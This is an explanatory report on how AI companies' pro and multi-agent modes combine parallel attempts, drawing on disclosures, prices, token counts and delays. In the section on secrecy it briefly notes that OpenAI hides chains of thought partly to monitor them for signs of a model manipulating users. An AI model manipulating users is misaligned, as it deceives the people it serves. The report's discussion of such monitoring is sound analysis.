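According to OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (August 2026), a primary agent orchestrates the subagents and combines their output in a "final synthesis". The guide also says that ultra in ChatGPT works the same way as a feature developers can switch on in the API. The documentation for that feature, OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, is therefore the most detailed public account of how ultra is likely to operate.

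When a developer enables the feature, the request goes to a *root agent*. The root agent can create subagents, assign each one a task, send it more information, give it follow-up work, wait for its results or interrupt it. The subagents use the same model and tools as the root agent, but each keeps its own context so that unrelated lines of work stay separate. Subagents can also create their own subagents. The root agent writes the answer after it receives the results.

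In one of OpenAI's examples, subagents review a proposed change to a program. One looks for errors, another for security problems, and a third for missing tests. The root agent then removes duplicate findings, resolves contradictions and returns a single list in order of importance.

Each agent in this example has a different task, so there are no competing answers to choose from. But OpenAI also recommends the feature for "exploring separate approaches to a problem concurrently", in which case several agents work on the same problem. A run of ultra can therefore be a division of labour or a set of parallel attempts, depending on the instructions and on what the root agent decides.

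By default, the API allows three subagents to be active at once, which makes four agents including the root agent and matches the number for ultra. The API does not limit the total number of subagents a run can create, so if ultra follows the same rule, more than four agents may contribute to an answer.

OpenAI's subagents have the same messaging tools as the root agent, unlike the workers in the orchestrated teams that did badly in Wang and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI also lists dividing work among parallel agents as one of three techniques it trained GPT-5.6 to use.

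OpenAI published scores for ultra on three benchmarks, next to those for Sol working as a single agent:

| Benchmark | Task | Sol | Ultra | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Demonstrating security flaws in complex software | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

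The last column shows what share of Sol's failures disappeared. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the failure rate fell from 11.2% to 8.1%. The gains of two to three percentage points eliminated a much larger share of failures on Terminal-Bench than on SEC-Bench Pro. OpenAI also charted results for teams of 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro. It found that adding agents produced better results in less time on all three benchmarks, although it estimated the times by simulation.

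The scores don't show whether coordination itself helped. Ultra uses more tokens than one agent, but so would four separate attempts by Sol. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation and use a good selector to choose among the separate attempts, as Wang and colleagues did for their teams. Readers also can't compare ultra with pro mode, because OpenAI's tables for GPT-5.6 have a column for Sol Ultra but none for Sol Pro.

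The announcement also attributes a system's score to a model. In the text, OpenAI credits Sol with a record 92.2% on BrowseComp, but its own table gives that score to Ultra and lists Sol at 90.4%. Both scores are higher than the 88% of the best competing model in the table, but a reader who relied on the text would overestimate what one agent can do.

OpenAI still offers multi-agent work with its next generation of models. In a documentation example for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instructs the model to give the notes for each of two software releases to a separate subagent, wait for both subagents to finish, and combine the results.

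### Google's Deep Think

When Google announced its Deep Think mode at its developer conference in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told reporters that it used recent research "including parallel techniques". Wiggers (2025) reported the remark in *‘Deep Think’ boosts the performance of Google’s flagship Google Gemini AI model* and described Google as "vague on the inner workings".

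Google gave more detail when it released Deep Think in August 2025. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says the method lets the model "generate many ideas at once and consider them simultaneously", and that the model may revise or combine these ideas before it answers. "Ideas" is vague, because an ordinary reasoning model can also consider several ideas, one after another, in a single chain. Jack Rae, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was more specific, describing "parallel chains of thought that can integrate with each other" (quoted in TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think*, 2025).

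TechTalks illustrates this with a mathematics problem. Deep Think might try a proof by contradiction while testing approaches based on two known theorems, then revise or combine them.

These statements suggest that Deep Think does more than majority voting or best-of-N, since neither method changes or combines the attempts. Aggregation would fit, and so would repeated rounds in which each new attempt draws on earlier ones. Google has not said which of these it uses, if either, or whether the chains exchange information while they are running or only after they finish. The announcement doesn't give the number of chains.

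Google has said more about training. It used new reinforcement learning techniques to "encourage the model to make use of these extended reasoning paths". The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) adds that this training could draw on more multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and that Google also gave the model access to a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems.

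This additional training implies that Deep Think has different weights from the standard model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the app, Deep Think looks like a setting of 2.5 Pro, because users select 2.5 Pro from the menu and then switch on Deep Think. ChatGPT listed OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-pro as a separate choice, but OpenAI described it as the standard model in another setting. The way a company presents a pro mode is therefore a poor guide to whether it uses the standard model.

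One version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, taking hours to reason about complex problems. Google shared that version with a small group of mathematicians and other academics. The app uses a faster "variation" of it, which reached only the bronze level on the same problems in Google's internal tests. Google has not explained why the app version is faster, but it could be using fewer or shorter parallel chains. Although the olympiad result is evidence of what the approach can achieve, it doesn't show how well the version available to subscribers in August 2025 performed.

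Even the bronze-level result is hard to compare with those of other models. In the model card, Google reports 60.7% for Deep Think on the olympiad problems and 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to a note on methods, the first figure is pass@1, while the olympiad results from MathArena, an independent site that tests models on mathematics competitions, are "best of 32". So the standard model's score drew on 32 attempts at each problem, while Deep Think's came from one run of a system that itself works through multiple chains in parallel. Google does not say how many chains it uses.

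The comparison may understate Deep Think's advantage over a single attempt by 2.5 Pro, which would probably have scored below 31.6%. But it can't show how much of the advantage came from more computation, because the amount of computation is known for only one of the two systems. For a pro mode, "pass@1" means one answer from the whole system, however many attempts the system made to produce it.

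Google described the next generation of the mode in similar terms. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributed its benchmark results to "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". It scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The new version built on the variants of 2.5 Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard in the mathematics olympiad and in an international programming contest.

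In 2026, Google released a major upgrade under the same name. *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. It also reports gold-medal performance on the 2025 olympiad problems, which the app version of the previous generation had not reached. The announcement describes uses in mathematics, materials science and engineering, but not the method. The jump on ARC-AGI-2 could have come from a better underlying model, more parallel chains or a better way of combining them, and customers can't tell which from the announcement.

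### xAI's Grok Heavy and multi-agent model

xAI released Grok 4 Heavy on the same day as Grok 4, July 9, 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) credits it to advances in "parallel test-time compute", with which the system can examine several hypotheses together. That is a clear statement that Heavy works in parallel. For the number of attempts there is only a picture. A sample of the interface shows Agent 1, Agent 2 and Agent 3, each with about ten minutes left. xAI does not state whether Heavy always uses three agents, sometimes uses more, or has room for only three on the screen.

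Elon Musk, who leads the company, gave a fuller account at the launch. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, the agents work on the input independently, then compare their findings and decide on the best answer, and Musk denied that they do this by majority vote. Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* quotes him as saying that agents that discover the trick to a problem share it with the others, and then "they essentially compare notes and yield an answer."

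A system like this could succeed where a majority vote fails. If one agent out of three finds the trick and the other two make the same mistake, a vote would return the mistake. But if the successful agent can explain its solution, the others may recognize that it is right. They may also persuade it to give up a correct answer. In his informal spoken description, Musk did not explain how the agents settle disagreements, which of them writes the final answer, or whether they share discoveries while working or only at the end.

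xAI calls Heavy both a "model" and a "version" of Grok 4. It describes the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4 at some length, but it does not connect any of that training to the use of parallel agents. Whether Heavy has its own weights is therefore unknown.

xAI's *Multi Agent* documents a later product, a test version of a model called Grok 4.20 multi-agent, which is intended for research tasks. Several agents "discuss and collaborate" on the request, and a *leader agent* draws the discussion together and writes the answer. The agents can specialize, for example in searching the web or analysing data, and can refine their results as they go. The documentation does not mention Heavy, so it can't supply the details missing for that product, although the discussion between agents resembles Musk's account.

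Here xAI states the number of agents, and customers can choose either 4 or 16. It recommends 4 for quick, focused questions and 16 for complex topics with many aspects.

Developers who don't use xAI's software package choose the number of agents through the reasoning effort setting. Low or medium effort gives them 4 agents, and the two higher levels give them 16. In OpenAI's API, a setting with the same name controls how much the model reasons within a mode. A researcher who ran both companies' products at "high effort" would therefore be changing the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's product but the number of agents in xAI's.

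The two companies also differ in what they let developers see. xAI returns the leader's answer and its tool calls. It encrypts the other agents' reasoning, tool calls and output so that developers can't read them, and includes this encrypted content only if the developer asks for it as context for a later request. OpenAI's multi-agent feature labels each piece of output with the agent that produced it, and a code sample in the documentation saves the subagents' text in a log. Developers can therefore read part of what each subagent contributed, but not its private reasoning.

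xAI describes the Grok 4.20 model as "optimized for orchestrating multiple agents". This may mean that the company trained it for the purpose, or only that it adjusted the surrounding software. Grok now comes from SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, which introduced Grok 4.5 together with the coding company Cursor in July 2026, as Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, reported.

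### Anthropic's benchmark methods

Anthropic's GPQA experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described earlier and published in February 2025, is the best-documented use of parallel attempts by any of the four companies. The attempts did not share information. Anthropic also named alternatives to the scoring model, including a majority vote and a second copy of Claude that checks the work.

Anthropic published charts that plot a majority vote, the scoring model and coverage together as the number of attempts grows. They show how far each selector fell short of coverage. The scoring model kept improving after the majority vote levelled off. None of the other three companies has published such a comparison for the products described above.

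Anthropic used a different procedure for software. According to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic generated many solutions to each problem in SWE-bench Verified, discarded those that failed certain tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. SWE-bench Verified is a version of the benchmark with 500 problems that human reviewers have checked.

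Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (May 2025) describes the same procedure in a note on its "high compute" scores. The system makes several attempts at each problem in parallel and discards any *patch* (a proposed change to the code) that breaks the project's visible regression tests. These tests check that existing features still work, so a patch can pass them without fixing the problem. An internal scoring model therefore chooses among the remaining patches. The benchmark grades the chosen patch with hidden tests, which Anthropic says were not used in the selection.

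This combines two of the selectors described earlier, and each makes up for a weakness of the other. The tests are reliable but detect only some kinds of error. The scoring model can assess whether a patch addresses the problem, but it might give a high score to one that looks convincing and breaks something else. Removing such patches first prevents the scoring model from selecting them.

Anthropic reported both standard and high-compute scores for the two Claude 4 models. A page by the coding company Verdent, Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, lists an equivalent pair of scores from Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

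| Model | Standard score | With parallel attempts | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 21% |

Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% with parallel attempts, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, scored 77.2% without them. Someone who overlooked the difference in method would conclude that the newer model was worse. Readers can avoid that mistake by checking Anthropic's note, but outsiders cannot repeat the test because the note omits the number of attempts and they do not have the scoring model.

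Anthropic also did not offer the procedure to customers in the Claude 4 announcement. The new features included running several tools in parallel, but that is a different kind of parallelism, since a single attempt can open three files at once.

At least one of Anthropic's more recent sets of scores does not involve parallel selection. According to *SWE-bench*, a reference page about the benchmark, the results for Claude Mythos Preview are averages over five trials in a standard configuration with maximum effort. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

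Averaging over five trials gives a steadier estimate of how well a single attempt does, without raising the score. If the model solves a problem in three of the five trials, it scores 60% on that problem. The same problem would count as solved under coverage, while a selector would return one patch, which could be correct or wrong. A score reported as an average over trials is easier to compare across models than one from a "high compute" procedure, even though both involve running the model several times.

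### The record by product

The table summarizes these announcements and documents. "Shown" means the company has published a picture of something without describing it in words, and "unsaid" means it has published neither a picture nor a description. The last two rows cover benchmark methods, and the others cover products.

| | Works in parallel | Number of attempts or agents | How it reaches one answer | Communication between attempts | Special training |
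|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-pro | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| OpenAI GPT-5 pro | Stated | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid; "setting" suggests none |
| OpenAI pro mode from GPT-5.6 on | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unclear; "aggregates the model work" | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| OpenAI ultra | Stated | Stated: 4 by default | Stated: lead agent writes it | Stated: agents exchange messages | Stated |
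| Google Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Stated | Unsaid | Partly stated: revises and combines ideas | Stated: chains can "integrate" | Stated |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think | Stated | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| xAI Grok 4 Heavy | Stated | Shown: 3 in a sample screen | Partly stated: agents compare notes, no majority vote | Stated | Unsaid |
| xAI Grok 4.20 multi-agent | Stated | Stated: 4 or 16 | Stated: leader agent writes it | Stated: agents discuss the request | Unclear; "optimized" |
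| Anthropic, GPQA test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Stated | Stated: equivalent of 256 | Stated: scoring model | Stated: none | Unsaid |
| Anthropic, "high compute" test of Claude 4 | Stated | Unsaid; "multiple" | Stated: visible tests, then scoring model | Unsaid | Unsaid |

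## What price, token counts and delay reveal

Customers can see a pro mode's price, the number of tokens they are billed for and how long it takes to answer. All three depend partly on the hidden method, so outsiders have used them to guess how many attempts a system makes and whether it makes them at the same time. This is easiest with OpenAI, which sells pro modes by the token. Lambert (2025) reports in *xAI's Grok 4* that Grok 4 Heavy is sold through a $300-a-month subscription, which gives no price for a single answer.

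### List prices

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed six models with a separately priced pro version. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, with input listed before output.

| Model | Standard | Pro | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $15 / $60 | $150 / $600 | 10 |
| o3 | $2 / $8 | $20 / $80 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | $15 / $120 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 / $14 | $21 / $168 | 12 |
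| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | $30 / $180 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $30 / $180 | 6 |

The tenfold price difference between o3-pro and o3 is partly an accident of timing, so it doesn't show that o3-pro makes ten attempts. The developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that o3 cost $10 and $40 until June 10, 2025, the day OpenAI launched o3-pro. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025) announced both the launch and an 80% price cut for o3, which it described as the "same exact model". At o3's old price, o3-pro would have cost twice as much as o3. OpenAI credited the cut to more efficient serving, which presumably made o3-pro cheaper to run as well, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the saving went into either price.

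The pro version of GPT-5.5 costs a smaller multiple of the standard price than the pro version of GPT-5.4 did. The multiple halved because the standard price doubled while the pro price stayed the same. OpenAI may have reduced the number of parallel attempts, accepted a smaller margin on pro, or raised its margin on the standard model. OpenAI states in the GPT-5.5 system card that the pro version is the same model using parallel test-time compute, but the number of attempts still can't be worked out from the price multiple.

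### From prices to billed tokens

If pro tokens cost 12 times as much as standard ones but a task costs only 11 times as much, the pro version used slightly fewer billed tokens. This calculation works for several of the older models.

Salis reports results from ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% at about $1.52 per task, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% at $16.41. The Pro version cost 10.8 times as much per task, but its price per token was 12 times as high, so OpenAI billed about 10% fewer tokens for it. If the Pro version made several attempts at each puzzle, OpenAI apparently did not bill for all of them, and the higher price per token had to cover the unbilled attempts.

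The token counts for o1-pro are even harder to reconcile with billing for every parallel attempt. When Willison (2025) asked it to draw a pelican in March 2025, the reported counts were 704 reasoning tokens on one run and 960 on another. If ten attempts had shared the 960 tokens, they would have averaged 96 each, which is very little for a reasoning model. Either o1-pro ran one short chain of reasoning or the count left out most of the tokens it generated.

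OpenAI seems to have billed more tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. A Hacker News user, behnamoh, guessed that the model runs 12 agents in parallel and merges their answers, but gave no evidence for the number. Another user, SwellJoe, replied with measured average costs of $1.12 per benchmark task for GPT-5.5 and nearly $23 for the pro version. That is about 20 times the cost at 6 times the price per token, which implies 3.4 times as many billed tokens. OpenAI may have started to bill more of the hidden work, or these tasks may have needed longer reasoning than the ARC-AGI puzzles.

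Billing became more informative with GPT-5.6 because the extra cost of pro mode now comes from the number of tokens used, which a flat premium used to obscure. OpenAI adds up the tokens from all the work behind an answer and charges the standard rate for them, though older pro models keep their old prices. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at the same $10 and $50 as GPT-6 Astra but warns that a typical request costs several times more.

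*GPT-5.6 Sol Pro Max Fast* (2026) tried this with a short greeting:

| Setting | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 5 | $0.0002 |
| Pro, medium effort | 1,527 | 30 | $0.0085 |
| Pro, max effort, priority service | 1,515 | 30 | $0.0170 |

The reported reasoning token count was zero in pro mode, so reasoning does not account for the increase. The extra input suggests that the system gave the model about 1,500 tokens of text that the customer did not write, such as instructions for judging or merging answers. The 30 output tokens could be five short greetings and a final one, or a single longer greeting. The system may also process a trivial prompt differently from a hard one.

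The greeting test used only one prompt, so it can't distinguish repeated readings of the prompt from fixed instructions. A better experiment would vary the prompt's length. If a tester adds 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text and the billed input rises by 90,000, the system has probably read the prompt nine times, as it would with eight attempts and an aggregator. This method assumes that OpenAI counts the input of every internal call, which is implied but not explicit in its billing rule.

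### Errors in the count

These inferences depend on accurate token counts, and the counts for GPT-5.6 were not always accurate. In July 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum who runs chess games between language models reported being billed for 466,818 output tokens for a single move, "d1d4", made in standard mode without tools. A separate field in the same response listed 21,064 reasoning tokens. The first figure is about 22 times the second, which could be mistaken for evidence that standard mode secretly makes 22 attempts.

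Delay provided the check. The request took 226 seconds, so the larger count would have required about 2,000 tokens a second. With the smaller count, all 715 of the user's GPT-5.6 requests ran at roughly 60 to 92 tokens a second. The user and others on the forum worked out what had probably gone wrong. GPT-5.6 divides its reasoning into chunks of about 512 tokens, and the counter seems to have added the running total again after each chunk. For a completed chain of *R* reasoning tokens and a very short answer, this gives

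reported output ≈ *R*²/1024 + 3*R*/2

so doubling the reasoning almost quadruples the bill for a long chain. The formula also explains a more extreme complaint, *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, in which a single mathematics question cost $250. Its reasoning stopped at 128,000 tokens, for which the formula gives 16.2 million, and the customer reported a charge for 16 million. OpenAI staff on the forum passed the chess user's report to a specialist team.

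Researchers have tried to check hidden token counts without relying on the seller. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduces PALACE, which estimates the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer alone. Such an estimate could expose a large billing error, but it gives only a total, which many different methods can produce.

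### What a total leaves open

Suppose a system makes *N* attempts of *t* tokens each and then spends *a* tokens on choosing among them or writing a new answer:

total tokens = *N* · *t* + *a*

A bill for 90,000 tokens fits each of the following:

| Method | *N* | *t* | *a* | Tokens in sequence | Delay at 75 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts and an aggregator | 8 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 4 min 27 s |
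| Four longer attempts and an aggregator | 4 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 min 40 s |
| One long chain | 1 | 90,000 | 0 | 90,000 | 20 min |

The delay separates these three cases because the attempts run at the same time, while the aggregator starts only after they finish. But the delay and the total together still don't identify the method. Five attempts of 17,500 tokens with a 2,500-token aggregator would have the same total and delay as the eight attempts in the first row, as would fifteen attempts of 5,000 tokens with a 15,000-token aggregator.

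Together, the total and the delay do give a minimum. A system that produces 90,000 tokens in the time it takes to write 20,000 in sequence must have 4.5 streams running on average, so it makes at least five attempts. In general,

*N* ≥ total tokens ÷ tokens in sequence

To use this, an outsider has to know how fast the model generates tokens, which varies a lot. For GPT-6 Astra Pro, OpenRouter lists 23 tokens a second from one host, 43 from another and 112 on a cheaper service tier. A delay of 4 minutes 27 seconds would imply at least about three attempts at the highest of these speeds and about 15 at the lowest.

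In *GPT-5 pro*, Willison (2025) reports that the model took 6 minutes and 8 seconds to draw a pelican, and that OpenAI billed 9,205 output tokens, or about 25 per second. At 75 tokens per second, a single chain of that length would have taken about two minutes. The other four minutes could be due to work that OpenAI did not bill, slower hardware or time in a queue.

### Rival explanations

Outsiders have proposed several methods for pro modes. In December 2024, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* said that o1 pro mode relied on parallel generation. It cited OpenAI's first charts for o1, where a shaded area showed the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples. In a reply to readers, Interconnects said that pro mode probably used a vote. In July 2025, Lambert described two kinds of parallel compute. In one, an orchestrator gives search agents different parts of a task. The other, "parallel, ranked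 generation", is a form of best-of-N.

An aggregator and a single longer chain are also possible, although OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.5 Pro rules out the longer chain for that product. The five explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Delay | Streaming the answer as the model writes it | Spread of token totals on the same prompt | Tasks with no checkable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
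| One longer chain | Rises with total tokens | Possible | About the same as one attempt | May improve |
| Majority vote | Longest attempt | Not until the vote | Smaller | No improvement |
| Ranked attempts | Longest attempt plus scoring | Not until the ranking | Smaller | Depends on the scoring model |
| Aggregator | Longest attempt plus a new answer | Possible for the new answer | Smaller | May improve |
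| Orchestrator | Depends on how the task divides | Possible for the merged answer | Often larger | May improve on divisible tasks |

Streaming is weak evidence, partly because a company can send a finished answer in pieces so that it looks like streaming.

The spread of token totals is more useful because a tester can measure it by repeating one prompt. If a system makes *N* independent attempts, their lengths partly average out, and the spread of the total relative to its mean shrinks by a factor of √*N*. Suppose the standard setting uses an average of 10,000 tokens on a question, with a standard deviation of 4,000, or 40% of the mean. Eight independent attempts would average 80,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 11,300, or 14%. A single chain eight times as long would probably still vary by about 40%. An orchestrator could vary even more, since it may create two subagents on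 one run and six on the next. The estimate fails if the system stops slow attempts early or decides how many to make after seeing the question.

Because OpenAI lets users set effort separately from pro mode, a tester can use delay to check for parallel work without knowing the model's speed in advance. The tester could find a question on which pro mode at low effort and standard mode at max effort use about the same number of tokens, then time both on the same service tier. If pro mode is consistently much faster, it is probably working in parallel. Raising the effort in standard mode also shows what longer reasoning achieves without pro mode. Dubach reports that going from high to max effort raises GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a benchmark index from 57 to 61 points and more than doubles the estimated cost of a task.

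Lambert compared how many web pages Grok 4 Heavy and ordinary Grok 4 visited on three requests. Heavy visited 190, 29 and 96 pages, and ordinary Grok 4 visited 226, 19 and 58. Heavy's interface always showed four agents, though Lambert cautioned that the display might be misleading. Four agents that each carried out a full search would be expected to visit about four times as many pages as ordinary Grok 4. The agents may have divided the work, visited many of the same pages or stopped sooner, but three requests are too few to tell.

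### Imitating a pro mode

A tester can also build a substitute for pro mode and compare the two. The tester sends a question to the standard setting several times, then asks the model to choose the best answer or write a new one. Because OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens, the tester has to request a summary of the reasoning with each answer, or the model will have little basis for comparing the answers. The tester then runs pro mode on the same questions at the same effort level.

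If a known method is as accurate as the pro mode, it is enough to explain the pro mode's results on those questions, and customers may be able to get the same quality without the pro mode. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the pro mode uses that method. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, two quite different methods, a model judge and a majority vote, were about equally accurate. Small tests are also likely to miss real differences in accuracy. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 80%, two independent sets of answers could differ by 11 percentage points by chance alone.

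Questions on which the hypotheses predict different results are more informative than an average score over many questions. A tester could collect questions on which the standard setting's most common answer is wrong. If the pro mode usually gets these right, it is not simply choosing the most common answer from several attempts by the standard model.

If the imitation does worse, the company may, for example, have used a better scoring model, given its aggregator the full hidden reasoning, or trained the model for the task. The software around the model can also make a large difference, even with the same model. On ARC-AGI-3, a later set of puzzles, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by letting it retain its reasoning and compress earlier context. These changes also cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

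Both systems also need to run on the same day. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) found that the accuracy gap between two effort levels of one model varied from 7 to 26 percentage points across four dates. Its method, SWAP, avoids this problem by sending each question twice in random order, once at the effort level the customer paid for and once at a lower one. A program then grades both answers. If a reseller secretly treats the requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, and the paid one has a 0.8% chance of being better seven times in a row. The researchers could certify 20 of 27 models with SWAP. Six of the seven commercial resellers they audited failed on at least one model.

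The same design could show that pro mode answers better than standard mode, but not how it does so. It would also reveal when a tester had run standard mode by mistake. According to OpenRouter's guide to GPT-5.6, only OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure apply the pro setting, although Amazon's service accepts requests that include it. A tester who used Amazon's service could therefore compare an imitation of pro mode with standard mode and wrongly conclude that the imitation matched pro.

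Yang and colleagues have come closest to making this comparison on 2026 models. They ran each model several times and had it choose among its own answers, then compared the results with single attempts and other selectors, but not with a commercial pro mode. The cost figures for GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro cover the real products but include no imitation for comparison.

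## Why companies disclose so little

In the announcements, guides and model cards described above, no company explains why it withholds the number of attempts or the method of choosing among them. OpenAI's guide to pro mode, for example, covers billing, waiting time and reasoning effort, but not the method or the reason for omitting it. Any explanation has to draw on what the companies have said about other secrets, or on what outsiders infer from the companies' interests.

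### Reasons stated for other secrets

The closest explanation concerns reasoning tokens. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post in which OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, explains why customers can't read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI wants to be able to monitor the chain for signs that the model is, for instance, manipulating the user. This requires the model to reason freely, so OpenAI does not train the chain to comply with its policies, and it does not want to show users a chain without that training. It also cites user experience and "competitive advantage", and acknowledges that hiding the chain has disadvantages.

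The monitoring argument also applies to parallel attempts, since each has its own chain of thought, but it is only an argument for hiding the text. OpenAI could report that pro mode made eight attempts without showing what any of them said. It already reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response without showing the tokens themselves. Developers who don't let OpenAI store their conversations receive the reasoning in encrypted form, which they can send back with the next request but can't read.

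In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), some companies gave broader reasons for withholding information. The index scored 13 AI developers on 100 *indicators*, each a specific piece of information that a company might publish. For 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and that it withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave more specific reasons for not disclosing the amount of computation used in training. It argued that competitors could combine this figure with other details to work out its approach, and that "bad actors" might find security vulnerabilities in the same way. These reasons could also apply to parallel attempts, but neither company's statement mentions them.

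### Competition

Outsiders are most likely to infer that competition also explains the secrecy about pro modes. Finding a good method can take many experiments, and a rival who learned the result could skip most of them. For example, a company might discover that eight attempts and a trained aggregator beat 30 attempts and a vote. Lambert found that Grok 4 searched the web in much the same style as OpenAI's o3, and he took this as confirmation that "major technical differentiation doesn't last long" among the leading developers.

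However, the basic algorithms are already public, and OpenAI published some of its own results with them. The post in which OpenAI cites competitive advantage also reports how o1 did on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students, with three methods:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 74% |
| Majority vote | 64 | 83% |
| Ranking by a learned scoring function | 1,000 | 93% |

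OpenAI was just as open about a version of o1 with extra programming training, which competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many more candidate programs and picked 50 using the contest's public test cases, test cases the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points. OpenAI calculated that submitting candidates at random would have scored 156 on average.

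OpenAI hid the reasoning but published the numbers of attempts and named the parts of the selector. It did not explain how it trained the scoring function. If it made these choices for competitive reasons, it apparently thought rivals could do little with the numbers of attempts. But these were research results, and in a product the number of attempts also reveals something about running costs.

### Distillation

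*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* gives it as one of OpenAI's reasons for hiding the chain of thought. That is an inference, because OpenAI's 2024 post does not mention distillation. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which is part of the transparency index, OpenAI's answer refers to its unwillingness to show users an unaligned chain of thought. The report also includes a sentence about withholding reasoning tokens "to prevent model distillation", but it does not confirm the inference, because it comes from a sample answer that the index's researchers wrote about an imaginary "Model A".

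Companies have reason to worry about distillation. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1, according to Asimov Addendum. The less text a company shows, the harder it is for another developer to copy a model's reasoning this way.

Hidden attempts would be especially useful to a rival, which could use them to train its own models. If a customer could see eight attempts and which one the system chose, each request would yield seven comparisons between a preferred answer and a rejected one, and developers can train scoring models on such comparisons. If the system used an aggregator instead, the eight attempts and the final answer would form a worked example of aggregation.

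The risk of distillation is a good reason to hide the attempts, but it doesn't explain why a company would hide how many there are, since a competitor can't train a model on that number. Companies also differ in how much they hide. xAI encrypts its subordinate agents' output, as a company worried about distillation might, while OpenAI's multi-agent feature lets developers read some of its subagents' text.

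### Freedom to change the product

A company that publishes the number of parallel attempts its model makes has to update that number whenever it changes. The company may want to make fewer attempts when its servers are busy, or more at hard questions. No company has given this as a reason for not disclosing the number, but Lambert noted that Grok 4 Heavy might not always use the four agents shown in its interface.

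If a company never says how many attempts its pro mode makes, it can reduce the number without outsiders being able to identify the change. Outsiders could compare two versions of OpenAI's o3 only because ARC Prize had tested the preview that OpenAI presented in December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the version released later did significantly worse on ARC Prize's reasoning tests. ARC Prize said that the public version was a different model, tuned for use in products. It added that every compute setting on sale was smaller than the one it had tested, as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

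But a company can publish a number without promising to keep it. OpenAI says that ultra uses four agents "by default", which leaves it free to use more or fewer. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 developers publish a change log, where they could announce any change. OpenAI has already said that the behavior of its older pro models will stay the same, yet it still doesn't describe that behavior.

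### Pricing

The number of attempts would also help customers judge whether a pro mode is worth its price. GPT-5.4 Pro cost 12 times as much per token as GPT-5.4. If customers had learned that it made four attempts, they might have asked what the rest of the money was for. Some might have run the standard model several times and combined the answers themselves. As Lambert points out, outsiders don't know what any of these models cost to run, so they can't tell how much of a premium is profit.

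Customers had reason to ask what they were paying for with GPT-5.4 Pro. *GPT-5.4's Higher Performance, Higher Price* reports that the model scored 57 points on a set of ten benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, at a cost of $2,950. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57.2 at a cost of $892.

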